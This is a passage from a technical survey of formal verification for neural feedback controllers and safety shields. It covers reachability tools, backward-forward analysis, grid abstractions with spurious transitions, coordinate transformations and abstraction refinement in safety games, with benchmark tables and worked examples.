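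| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA 1) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | n/a |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | n/a |
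| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | n/a |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – | n/a |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – | n/a |

CLIPPER completed six proofs to CORA's five. It has a larger advantage over OvertPoly, whose grid-based enclosures it inherits. The unicycle proof takes OvertPoly over an hour and CLIPPER 79 s. For a false specification about an airplane with 12 state variables, CLIPPER computed sets in 14.6 s, immrax took 61.1 s, and CORA was inconclusive.

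CORA produced the smallest final set on six instances, compared with two for CLIPPER. It is also faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems, which Akinwande and colleagues attribute to the wrapping effect. CLIPPER outputs its sets as axis-aligned boxes, while CORA uses zonotopes, and in these three systems the set rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER compensates for the boxes by cutting more often, which takes time.

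The comparison is less fair to CROWN-Reach, the only one of these tools without a discrete-time mode. Akinwande and colleagues had to change its source code, so its four solved instances may not reflect how it performs on the continuous problems it was built for. CLIPPER's comparison also uses the 2025 competition suite. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), published in July, covers a newer edition with four tools and 12 benchmarks.

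CLIPPER never split on a neuron in any of these benchmarks. Most of the looseness came from the dynamics, and the controllers were small. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, but only 7 were undecided during the first concrete run. For systems like these, better neural network bounds alone would remove little of the excess conservatism.

### FABRIC

A forward analysis accumulates error with every step, so running it for fewer steps also limits the error. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) analyse the early steps forwards from the starting set and the last few backwards from the target, then compare the two results where they meet.

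As in the earlier crash and parking bay examples, the backward part needs an outer approximation for dangers and an inner one for goals. To prove that a drone never hits a wall, we must show that the forward sets avoid the wall and that the last one also avoids every state from which some gust could drive the drone into the wall. To prove that the drone reaches its landing pad, we must show that the last forward set lies inside the set of states from which the drone reaches the pad under any gusts.

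The outer approximation is very loose at first, because the earlier state is constrained only to lie somewhere in the operating region. To tighten it, the program computes a box of possible earlier states, takes that box as the new operating region, and repeats. Smaller regions allow tighter bounds on the network and the dynamics. On the attitude benchmark, this refinement reduced the volume of the outer set about 200-fold, making it more than 2,900 times smaller than the set from the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP. The refinement is slow, though, and with the smallest controller it raised the time from 78 s to 1,166 s.

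FABRIC computes an inner approximation by proposing a box and accepting it only if a sound forward analysis confirms that every state in it reaches the target. One method of proposing a box shrinks the outer box. Another, CRISP, samples states, keeps those whose computed successors all lie in the target, and fits a large box inside their convex hull. On the cart benchmark, the older tool BURNS found inner sets 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as the best of FABRIC's. On the unicycle and attitude benchmarks, BURNS found none with any volume, while CRISP always did.

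Akinwande and colleagues then compared the combined strategy with forward analysis alone, using three sizes of controller per system. The table below lists the times in seconds for the largest controllers. The last column is the total time for the two FABRIC runs, since a single forward run settles both properties.

| System | Backward steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach target | FABRIC, avoid danger | FABRIC, both |
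|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 5 of 20 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 3 of 50 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 2 of 10 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

FABRIC therefore helps on the unicycle, where it is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast for both properties together, depending on the controller. It takes about twice as long on attitude control and roughly eight times as long on the cart, where the forward analysis takes only seconds anyway. It would still be useful for attitude control if only the avoid property mattered, as it often does in a safety check. The numbers of forward and backward steps were fixed in advance, and a better division might change these results. The experiment measures computing time, so it doesn't show whether FABRIC can prove specifications that forward analysis cannot.

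### Inconclusive verdicts

An inconclusive verdict on a neural controller also leaves open whether the system is safe. α,β-CROWN usually returns one because it reached its time limit during branch-and-bound.

CLIPPER's test on an emergency braking system shows how many false rejections this verdict can cause. The controller must stop the car before it hits a stationary obstacle, using camera images that a second neural network generates from the distance to the obstacle. An earlier analysis by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided, although 5,000 simulations in each of these had found no collision. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe, so a check based on the earlier analysis would have wrongly refused at least that many. The other 2,752 remained undecided after experiments that took 120 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

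Part of that progress came from a check that does not bound the network. The controller's output always lies between 0 and 1, and drag slows the car even with no braking. If the car has enough room to stop under the worst output in that range, the cell is safe whatever the network outputs. This check takes microseconds. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the remaining cells, unlike the competition benchmarks, will need splits on the controller's neurons.

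### A tighter verifier or an easier controller

Engineers who get an inconclusive verdict can either change the controller or improve the verifier and leave the controller's behaviour as it is. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) improves the verifier by adding second-order information to the bounds, which makes them tighter on small pieces. In a test over ten time steps, with a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller (one that replans by optimisation at each step), this substantially reduced the number of branches.

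The case for changing the controller is that two networks can behave identically and still differ in how hard they are to verify. For x between −1 and 1, the network

u = 0.5 − 0.5 ReLU(x + 1)

also equals −0.5x. Its only neuron never receives a negative input in this range, so the verifier needs no triangle, no slope and no split. Training can favour networks of this kind. Li and colleagues point out that linear bound propagation is differentiable, so a training program can adjust the weights to improve the verifier's bounds as well as the controller's performance.

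The two navigation benchmarks give some evidence of how much adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its inputs, can help. They have the same dynamics, starting set, obstacle and network size, but one controller had standard training and the other had adversarial training. CLIPPER took 865.1 s for the standard controller and 105.5 s for the adversarially trained one. CORA's time fell by a larger factor, from 265.1 s to 7.4 s. The gain may come partly from the dynamics, since a less sensitive controller should keep the sets smaller and so reduce the error in the nonlinear terms.

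This comparison covers only one pair of controllers and does not report how well each one drives. A controller that reacts less to its inputs may take longer routes or correct its errors more slowly, which would offset some of the performance gained from having fewer safe actions rejected. An engineer who must verify a controller that someone else supplies also cannot retrain it. Where retraining is possible, its benefit depends on the source of the looseness. If most neurons are already decided, as with the unicycle, making the network easier to bound does not reduce the plant's own error unless it also shrinks the sets.

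## Grid abstractions and spurious transitions

The methods so far follow a set of states forwards from a known start, but a shield must work in whatever state the system is in. One way to achieve this is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and compute in advance where each action can lead from each cell. The result is a finite abstraction, a graph of cells that stands in for the continuous system. A program can search this graph completely, even when safety is undecidable for the system itself. But the graph records only which cell the system is in, not where in the cell, and this makes the check more cautious.

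### Controllable cells

The cells are usually the boxes of a regular grid. The graph has an edge for action a from cell C to cell C′ if at least one state in C can reach C′ in one step:

C → C′ under a, if δ(s, a) ∩ C′ ≠ ∅ for some s in C.

Here δ(s, a) contains every state that can follow s under a, so it has more than one member if there are disturbances.

Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, treat the graph as a safety game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks one of the cells that the action's edges lead to, and the controller wins if the game never reaches an unsafe cell. A cell is unsafe if any part of it is unsafe.

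To solve the game, the program starts with all the safe cells. It then removes every cell in which each action has at least one edge out of the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. This must happen eventually because there are finitely many cells. The cells left over are the controllable cells. They form the greatest fixed point, the largest set K that satisfies

K = {safe cells C : for some action a, every edge for a from C leads into K}.

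In each controllable cell, the most permissive shield allows every action whose edges all lead into K. No other safe strategy for this graph can allow more actions.

The shield is also sound for the real system. Suppose the state s is in a controllable cell C and the shield allows action a. Any next state s′ lies in some cell C′, and the graph has an edge for a from C to C′ because a can take s to s′. All edges for action a from C lead into K, so s′ is safe and the shield allows at least one action there. The same argument applies at every later step. It requires the graph to contain an edge for every real transition, but extra edges do not affect it.

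The converse is false. A strategy that uses the exact state may be safe even if no strategy that uses only the cell is safe, because a strategy that uses only the cell must treat all states in a cell alike.

### One decision for a whole cell

Suppose a robot on a line must keep its position x at or above 0. The action "back" subtracts 0.4 from x, and "stay" leaves x unchanged. "Back" is therefore safe whenever x is at least 0.4.

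With cells of width 1, "back" takes the cell [0, 1) to [−0.4, 0.6). Part of this range is below 0, so the shield blocks "back" everywhere in the cell, although the action would be safe in 60% of the cell. The table shows how the result depends on the cell width.

| Cell width | Shield refuses "back" on | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1) | [0.4, 1) |
| 0.5 | [0, 0.5) | [0.4, 0.5) |
| 0.3 | [0, 0.6) | [0.4, 0.6) |
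| 0.2 | [0, 0.4) | nothing |

Cells of width 0.3 give a worse result than cells of width 0.5 because the position of the borders matters as well as their spacing. Width 0.2 is exact because it puts a border at 0.4, and width 0.4 would also be exact for the same reason. Splitting existing cells never makes an exactly computed shield stricter, since all the old borders remain. As with splitting a reachable set, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension, so splitting only where it helps saves computation.

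### How one false edge spreads

All the edges in the robot example are real. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) defines a spurious transition as an edge that no state in its starting cell can take. Such edges appear when the program replaces the set of states that can follow a cell with a larger set containing it, and the larger set overlaps a cell that the true set does not.

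Suppose a vehicle covers 40% of its remaining distance x to a barrier at each step, so that x⁺ = x − 0.4x. It never passes the barrier, so every start with x ≥ 0 is safe. With cells of width 1, the cell [0, 1) leads to [0, 0.6). But a program that treats the two appearances of x as independent gets a range from −0.4 to 1 and adds a false edge to the unsafe cell [−1, 0). If it computes every other edge exactly, the search then removes the cells as follows.

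| Round | Cell removed | Next states | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1) | [0, 0.6) | False edge to [−1, 0) |
| 2 | [1, 2) | [0.6, 1.2) | Can reach [0, 1) |
| 3 | [2, 3) | [1.2, 1.8) | Reaches [1, 2) |
| 3 | [3, 4) | [1.8, 2.4) | Can reach [1, 2) |
| 4 | [4, 5) | [2.4, 3) | Reaches [2, 3) |

After four rounds no cell remains, so the check rejects every start, although seven of the eight edges in the graph are real. If the vehicle had a second action, stopping, the cell [0, 1) would stay controllable, and the shield would only block the vehicle from driving on from there.

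### Paths that no trajectory follows

A path through the graph can be spurious even when all its edges are real. If the robot starts in [2, 3) and goes back three times, it ends at 0.8 or higher. But the graph has a path from [2, 3) through [1, 2) and [0, 1) to the unsafe cell [−1, 0). Each edge is real because 2.3 leads to 1.9, 1.3 leads to 0.9, and 0.3 leads to −0.1. To follow the whole path, however, the robot would have to jump from 1.9 to 1.3 within one cell and from 0.9 to 0.3 within the next.

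This is a form of the wrapping effect, because the graph encloses the set of possible states in whole cells after every step. *Correct-by-construction control synthesis for buck converters with event-triggered state measurement* (2019) deals with it by computing several steps at once. One mode of the paper's voltage converter always lasts the same amount of time, so a single edge can cover a longer period. For the robot, a single edge covering three steps back would lead from [2, 3) to [0.8, 1.8), with no path to the unsafe cell.

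Spurious paths have little effect on the robot's shield, because it reads the position again before each action and "stay" is always available. But if the controller has no action that would prevent a spurious path, the search removes every cell on that path.

An edge from a cell to itself creates another such path, on which the system stays in the cell forever. This path doesn't matter if the system only has to avoid danger, but it prevents any proof that the system eventually reaches a goal. All three systems that Peper and colleagues tested must reach a goal. The table shows how many of the truly safe cells they could verify with each of three ways of computing edges. They determined which cells were truly safe by a separate analysis on a dense grid.

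| System | Cells | Boxes | Polytopes | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system that spirals inwards | 10,000 | 93.1% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| Car that must climb a hill | 10,000 | 83.6% | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| Unicycle model of a vehicle | 216,000 | 21.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% |

Sampling adds an edge only if a simulated state has made that transition, so it adds no spurious transitions. It still verified only 27% of the safe unicycle cells, so most of the failures there must have another cause.

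Self-loops were a large part of the problem. Peper and colleagues removed a cell's self-loop if they could show that trajectories leave the cell within a limited number of steps. This experiment started from slightly lower figures. The verified share of the unicycle's safe cells rose from 24% to 63% with sampled edges and from 19.5% to 40.1% with polytopes, but only from 19.2% to 19.6% with boxes. Boxes give each cell more successors, so other spurious paths probably remain after the self-loops are removed.

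Cell size also had a large effect. For the car on the hill, boxes verified 8.1% of the safe cells on a grid of 400 cells and 83.6% on the grid of 10,000.

### A shield for a bouncing ball

Brorholt and colleagues compared guaranteed and sampled edges on a bouncing ball whose state consists of its height and velocity. The ball loses between 3% and 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 s a player decides whether to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 m above the ground. The shield must keep the ball from coming to rest.

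The guaranteed edges came from JuliaReach, a reachability tool that over-approximates the states the ball can reach from a cell. The sampled edges came from simulating a regular pattern of points in each cell for 0.1 s, using the worst case for random effects, and recording the cells where the simulations ended.

| Source of edges | Cell width | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 0.02 | | | No shield found |
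| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Start judged unsafe |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | Time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Shield with guarantee |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 2 × 2 points | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | 4 × 4 points | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 4 × 4 points | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | 16 × 16 points | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run found |

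The second row is a clear false rejection. It uses the same cells and model as the third row, where the tool found a guaranteed shield, so only the longer time step can have caused the rejection. The failure at width 0.02 is harder to interpret. Sampling produced a shield at that width that passed its tests, but the sampling may have missed edges that a guaranteed method would have to include.

The long computing times come from the number of queries. The grid of width 0.01 has 3.6 million cells, so with two actions the tool must compute 7.2 million reachable sets. This takes 41 hours in total, but only about 20 ms per set. The ball's dynamics are linear between bounces, which suits JuliaReach, so nonlinear systems would probably take longer.

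Where both methods produced a shield, the two largely agreed, with the guaranteed one slightly more cautious.

### What sampling can and cannot assure

Since simulations can miss real edges, the soundness proof does not apply to a sampled graph. Brorholt and colleagues instead tested each shield with an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions, because a trained agent might have learned to avoid danger by itself. A million episodes without a violation show, with 99% confidence, that the chance of an unsafe episode is at most about five in a million for that agent. The chance could be higher for an agent that steers towards gaps in the shield.

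Their tests on an industrial voltage converter show that missing edges can also hide the effects of a coarse grid. The controller must keep the output within 0.5 V of 15 V. With cells of width 0.05 and two sample points per dimension, the method produced a shield that passed its tests. With three or four points per dimension, it classified the starting state as unsafe, because the extra points revealed edges that left the game with no winning strategy. Since the first shield caused no violation in testing, the edges it lacked probably belonged to paths that rarely or never occur in real runs. With cells of width 0.02, all three sampling densities produced a shield.

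Peper and colleagues certify their sampled graphs by drawing random states until a statistical bound shows, with 99% confidence, that a state drawn at random from the whole space takes an unrecorded edge less than 1% of the time. They also read this certificate as a guarantee that the graph contains every edge with a probability of at least 1%. On their grids, that guarantee covers no edges, because none is that likely. In a grid of 10,000 equal cells, a random state lands in a given cell only 0.01% of the time, so the unseen 1% could include all the edges from 100 cells. This matters a great deal for a shield if those cells lie next to an obstacle.

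### Coordinates that suit the motion

A grid works badly when the system moves at an angle to the cell borders. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an oscillator whose state circles the origin, turning by 1.2 radians per step. The state space runs from −2 to 2 in each direction, with a disc-shaped obstacle at the centre. Every trajectory that starts outside the disc stays outside, but with square cells of width 1, the search removes all 16 cells from the safe set.

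Suppose the disc lies within the four central cells, so those cells are unsafe. The point (0, 1.05) is just outside them. One step takes it to about (0.98, 0.38), which is the same distance from the centre but inside a central cell. All eight cells that share a side with the central ones contain such points, so the search removes them in the first round. The four corner cells contain points that lead to these eight, so the search removes them in the second round.

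A finer grid cannot work for this example if the graph's edges are exact, at least inside the largest circle that fits in the square, although Brorholt and colleagues suggest that one could. A rotation preserves area, so a group of cells that the state never leaves must map onto itself. Since 1.2 radians is not a rational fraction of a full turn, repeated steps bring a point arbitrarily close to every other point at the same distance from the centre. The group would therefore have to consist of complete rings, which square cells cannot form. A sampled graph might still produce a shield, but only by missing edges.

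Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, shows that if some strategy still works when the system is slightly perturbed, a suitable finite abstraction will also yield a working strategy, though perhaps one that tolerates only smaller perturbations. The oscillator does not meet this condition because it has no control input to counter small inward pushes, which would eventually bring any trajectory to the obstacle if repeated at each step. Liu's result covers discrete-time systems and does not address how many cells the abstraction needs.

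Later work extends such results to other systems. Meng and Liu (2023), in *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems*, treat systems with random behaviour and note that unnecessary transitions are difficult to quantify in them. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) covers systems whose trajectories keep their order. It uses a pair of abstractions that can give different answers about whether a controller exists, and derives how small the cells must be for a chosen precision.

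For the oscillator, switching to polar coordinates, the angle and the distance r from the centre, solves the problem. Since r never changes, no trajectory crosses from one ring of cells to another, and the search removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

To find the edges from a cell in the new coordinates, the program maps the cell back to the original coordinates, applies the dynamics, and maps the result to the new coordinates. The earlier soundness proof still applies. If the new coordinates merge different states, the program must consider all of them, which makes the shield more cautious but keeps it sound.

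### Three transformed shields

Brorholt and colleagues tested the idea on three systems, using sampled edges. The first adds steering to the oscillator, so that a satellite can move inwards or outwards among several obstacles. Computing the shield took 10 s in polar coordinates instead of 2 min 41 s. The polar grid fitted the central obstacle tightly, whereas the original grid marked a wide area around it as unsafe, although flying straight ahead there is harmless.

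For the bouncing ball they replaced the height p with the mechanical energy per unit of mass,

E = 9.81p + v²/2,

which stays constant while the ball is in the air. They kept the velocity v as the second variable. Using height and energy instead made every cell unsafe, because the energy depends on v² and so does not show whether the ball is rising or falling.

The shield with energy and velocity took 1.3 s to compute. Brorholt and colleagues report this as an improvement of three orders of magnitude over the 19 minutes in their 2023 study, but a like-for-like improvement would probably be closer to a hundredfold. The 19 minutes were for a grid of 3.6 million cells, whereas the original grid in the new comparison has 520,000. In 2023, a grid of 900,000 cells took 2 min 14 s with the same sampling density.

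The third system is a cart that must balance a pole. Brorholt and colleagues knew of no quantity that stays constant in this system, so they estimated a useful transformation from a coarse grid of 400 cells. A full search on this grid removes every cell, so they stopped it after three rounds, before the spurious paths had grown long. The remaining cells roughly showed the shape of the safe region. They then fitted a cubic curve through the middle of this region and measured the pole's angular velocity relative to that curve. In the new coordinates, a full search on 400 cells gave a usable shield.

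They also trained agents under each shield. The table gives the results for agents that learned in the original coordinates.

| System | Cells, original | Cells, transformed | Return, no shield | Return, original shield | Return, transformed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite (higher is better) | 176,400 | 27,300 | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball (lower is better) | 520,000 | 650 | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
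| Cart and pole (lower is better) | 900 | 400 | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The satellite's return was 30% lower under the original shield than without a shield, and nearly twice as high under the transformed shield as under the original. This would be expected if the original shield blocked safe routes around the central obstacle. The differences for the ball were small. When the agents also learned in the transformed coordinates, the transformed shield again gave the best result for the satellite and the ball, while the cart's returns were all 0.000.

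These figures do not isolate the effect of permissiveness. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that plots of the two shields looked sufficiently alike, and they state that neither shield is more permissive overall. Each therefore allows some actions that the other refuses, and part of the difference in returns may depend on where those actions lie. A different standard of similarity would also have changed the savings in cell count. The paper reports no spread between training runs.

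### UPPAAL COSHY

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the sampling method into an automatic tool within UPPAAL, a widely used program for modelling and checking timed systems. The user gives a model, a safety property and the grid. The tool finds the edges with UPPAAL's simulator, so it also handles models that call ordinary program code. It repeats each simulation a chosen number of times instead of going through random effects systematically, as the 2023 method does, so it can more easily miss rare outcomes. None of the shields in the paper's tests allowed an unsafe run in 10,000 trials, a hundredth as many as in the earlier tests.

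Users of the tool must also decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe, because the ball can fall faster than the highest speed the grid covers. If they count it as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, even though the hit would not bring the ball to rest. Counting it as safe makes the shield more permissive, but requires good reason to believe that nothing dangerous lies beyond the border.

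A fine grid needs a lot of memory, which is a problem for the small computers built into many devices. The ball's grid has 1,430,000 cells, and Brorholt and colleagues report that a coarser one gives a less permissive shield or none at all. But neighbouring cells often allow the same actions. An algorithm called CAAP merges such cells into larger rectangles and stores them as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. After the ball's shield had been computed in 218 s, CAAP took 53 s to reduce it to 2,972 regions. It also reduced a shield for the voltage converter from 136,800 cells to 571 regions.

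The compact shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so the compression neither adds nor removes false rejections. The compression doesn't save time in finding the edges, because the tool must build the full grid first. Transforming the state space reduces that work too. With energy in place of height, the tool needed 1,300 cells and 5 s for the ball, and CAAP then reduced the result to 79 regions.

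## Refining an abstraction from failed safety games

In most of the grids so far, the user had to choose a single width for all cells. But a shield needs narrow cells mainly near the border between safe and unsafe actions. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement starts with a few large cells and splits only those that cause a proof to fail. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, presented the method for model checking, where the system is already finished, with no choices left open.

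### Splitting where a path breaks

The program builds an abstraction and searches it for a path to an unsafe cell. If it finds none, the system is safe. If it finds one, it checks whether a real trajectory can follow that path. If one can, the system is unsafe. Otherwise, the program splits a cell to remove the path and searches again.

The robot from the previous section, which moves back 0.4 at each step, shows how the test works. It starts in [2, 3) and takes three steps. The graph with cells of width 1 contains a path through [1, 2) and [0, 1) to the unsafe cell [−1, 0). The program tests this path by following the robot's real positions along it. The first step leads to [1.6, 2.6), but only [1.6, 2) lies in the path's next cell. The second step takes these positions to [1.2, 1.6), which does not overlap [0, 1), so the robot cannot follow the path past [1, 2).

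Within the cell [1, 2), the positions the robot can reach along the path begin at 1.6, while those that lead to [0, 1) end at 1.4. Splitting the cell anywhere from 1.4 to 1.6 separates the two groups. In the new graph, the robot needs at least four steps to reach the unsafe cell, so one split is enough to prove that three steps are safe.

### A counterexample with branches

In a safety game, a failed proof produces an environment strategy that defeats anything the controller does. The strategy must include a response to each of the controller's possible actions, so it is a tree that branches wherever the controller has a choice.

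For example, suppose a robot in a corridor must keep its position in [0, 1) and must move 0.4 back or forward at each step. Going back is safe from 0.4 upwards and going forward is safe below 0.6, so every position has at least one safe action. But if the whole corridor is a single cell, the environment wins the abstract game because it can choose the robot's position within the cell after seeing the action. It chooses 0.2 for a step back and 0.8 for a step forward, and the robot leaves the corridor either way. Each of these transitions is possible in the real corridor, so a test that followed one branch at a time would accept both. The strategy is spurious only because it requires the robot to be at both 0.2 and 0.8 when it chooses its action.

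The abstraction has to favor the environment to remain sound. In *Counterexample-guided Planning* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2012), the controller and the environment move from separate states, and the rules for merging states into cells treat them differently. The controller may move from one cell to another only if every state in the first cell has such a move, whereas the environment may do so if a single state has one. A controller that wins under these rules also wins the real game, but one that loses under them might still win the real game.

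In 2003, *Counterexample-guided Control*, by Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, extended refinement from checking systems to controlling them, including in safety games.

1. The program solves a coarse abstract game. If the controller wins, the loop stops, because the same strategy wins the real game.
2. If the controller loses, the program extracts a winning environment strategy and lays it out as a tree.
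3. It works from the leaves to the root and keeps, at each node, only the real states from which the environment can carry out the rest of the strategy. Where the environment moves, one suitable move is enough. Where the controller moves, every action must lead to a state that the program has kept.
4. If the starting state is still there at the root, the strategy is genuine and no safe controller exists.
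5. Otherwise the program splits a cell at a point where the strategy breaks down, and returns to the first step.

The robot leaves the corridor if it goes "back" from [0, 0.4) or "forward" from [0.6, 1). The environment can win only from a position where both actions fail, and there is none, so the root is empty. Splitting the cell at 0.4 separates the positions where "back" fails from the rest. The robot can then go forward from [0, 0.4) to [0.4, 0.8), and back from [0.4, 1) to [0, 0.6). The controller now wins, so the loop stops after one split.

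### Three verdicts from two operators

Luca de Alfaro and Pritam Roy developed a version of refinement that needs no counterexample tree. It sorts the cells into those where the controller surely wins, those where it surely loses, and those that are undecided. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *AbsSynthe*, combine their idea with the 2003 algorithm in a tool for digital circuits. A circuit's state consists of the values of its memory bits, called latches. At each step the environment chooses an input u, and the controller sees it and answers with an input c. The states from which the environment can force the next state into a set S are

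Pre(S) = {q : for some u and every c, δ(q, u, c) is in S},

where δ(q, u, c) is the next state. In the abstract game, a cell may have several successor cells for the same u and c, so there are two versions of this operator:

Pre⁺(S) = {C : for some u and every c, at least one successor of C is in S}

Pre⁻(S) = {C : for some u and every c, all successors of C are in S}.

Let γ(S) stand for all the real states in the cells of S. Brenguier and colleagues prove that

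γ(Pre⁻(S)) ⊆ Pre(γ(S)) ⊆ γ(Pre⁺(S)).

The first inclusion holds because a real next state must lie in one of the successor cells, all of which belong to S. The second holds because, if the real next state lies in γ(S), its cell is a successor cell that belongs to S.

The program starts from the unsafe cells and applies each operator repeatedly, adding the cells it finds, until it finds no new ones. The controller surely loses in the cells that Pre⁻ collects and surely wins in those that Pre⁺ leaves out. Cells that only Pre⁺ collects are undecided. When the corridor is a single cell, each action has one successor inside the corridor and one outside it, so only Pre⁺ collects the cell and it is undecided. After the split at 0.4, each part has an action with no unsafe successor, so the controller surely wins in both.

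*The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015)* (Jacobs, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) describes how another tool, Simple BDD Solver, chooses where to split. The solver searches the border between the winning and undecided cells for states that are not yet known to be winning but can move into the winning region. It then makes enough more variables visible to distinguish these states from their neighbours. The next round is certain to add these states to the winning region and usually adds many more, whereas a split deep inside the undecided region might not change any verdict.

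*Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues, 2023) applies the same three values to systems with more than two players and proves that any answer other than "undefined" also holds in the original model.

### Proving that a shield exists

Both tools stop once they reach a verdict for the starting states. A positive verdict proves that a safe controller exists, but a shield built from the final abstraction can still block many safe actions.

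The robot that may either go back or stay is the clearest example of this. With cells of width 1, staying is safe in every cell from 0 upwards. The controller is therefore certain to win before the program has split any cells, so the loop stops at once. The resulting shield still wrongly refuses "back" on [0.4, 1).

In the corridor, the loop stops one split too early.

| Cells | Verdict | "Back" wrongly refused on | "Forward" wrongly refused on |
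|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 1) | Undecided | [0.4, 1) | [0, 0.6) |
| [0, 0.4), [0.4, 1) | Controller wins | nothing | [0.4, 0.6) |
| [0, 0.4), [0.4, 0.6), [0.6, 1) | Controller wins | nothing | nothing |

The shield in the second row permits exactly one action in each cell, so a learning agent has no choices to make. In the third row, the agent again has a choice in the middle of the corridor, but a refinement loop that stops as soon as a shield exists never reaches that row.

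To refine for permissiveness, the program would have to classify each pair of a cell and an action. For the robot that may stay, "back" leads to an unsafe position from some points in [0, 1) but not from others, so this pair is undecided even though the cell is winning. Splitting the cell at 0.4 settles whether "back" is safe in each part and removes every false rejection on the line.

None of the refinement loops described here works this way. Henzinger and colleagues refine only while the abstract game has no winning controller. Simple BDD Solver stops once it finds that all the starting states are winning or that one is losing, and it does not output a strategy. Chatterjee and colleagues' loop stops when the controller can guarantee a required reward, and their paper presents it as an advantage that the resulting plans distinguish states only where the goal requires it. These stopping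 rules suit a controller, which needs only one good action per state, but a shield should permit as many actions as it safely can.

AbsSynthe does recover the other safe actions, but not by refining further. Once its loop has found that a controller exists, it removes the states already known to be losing and runs an ordinary fixed-point computation on the full circuit. This gives the exact set W of winning states. The controller may then choose any input c for which δ(q, u, c) lies in W, which is the most permissive rule possible. (AbsSynthe afterwards reduces the rule to a single answer per situation, since it has to build a circuit. A shield would leave out that step.)

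This second stage depends on the circuit being finite. A continuous system has no finite original game to fall back on, so its shield must either use the cells it already has or keep splitting them. If the border of the safe region is curved and the cells are boxes, some pairs stay undecided however often the program splits the cells. A loop that refines the abstraction to permit more actions would therefore need a tolerance. For example, it could stop when the undecided pairs cover less than 1% of the state space.

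### Layers of grids and lazy refinement

A program can limit the number of splits by preparing several grids, each with cells half as wide as the last. This multi-layer method uses the widest cells that give a clear answer. A lazy version computes the edges of a narrow cell only if the wider cell around it was undecided.

On a line 102.4 long, with layers of cell widths 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4, a uniform grid of the finest width has 256 cells. The lazy method first computes where "back" leads from each of the 64 widest cells, and only [0, 1.6) is undecided. It splits that cell in two, finds [0, 0.8) still undecided, and splits it again. The resulting cells, [0, 0.4) and [0.4, 0.8), are both clear. The method examines 68 cells instead of 256 and loses no precision.

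In more dimensions, undecided cells usually lie along the border of the safe region, and this border has one dimension fewer than the state space. Halving the width of every cell in all d dimensions multiplies the total number of cells by 2^d, but refining only the border cells this way multiplies the number along the border by about 2^(d−1). After five halvings, the finest layer needs very roughly 1/32 as many cells as a uniform grid. Lazy refinement thus makes finer grids practical, but high-dimensional grids remain difficult because the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

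The stopping rule also affects which safe actions the shield blocks. In this example, the program refined every cell where it was unclear whether "back" was safe. If it refined only cells without any winning action, it would not refine [0, 1.6), because the robot can safely stay there, and the shield would wrongly block "back" on [0.4, 1.6).

### When refinement is slower

Refinement has to solve a new game after every split, so it saves time only if it stops long before the abstraction is as detailed as the original. Brenguier and colleagues compared it with direct fixed-point computation on 534 circuits, with a limit of 500 s for each. Their best direct algorithm beat both of their refinement algorithms on the vast majority. They suspect that such low-level circuit descriptions hide the structure that a good abstraction would use.

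The exception was a family of counters that the environment can increment and the controller has to reset at the right moment. Each counter can reach an enormous number of states, but the winning strategy is simple, and the refinement algorithms solved more of these problems within the limit.

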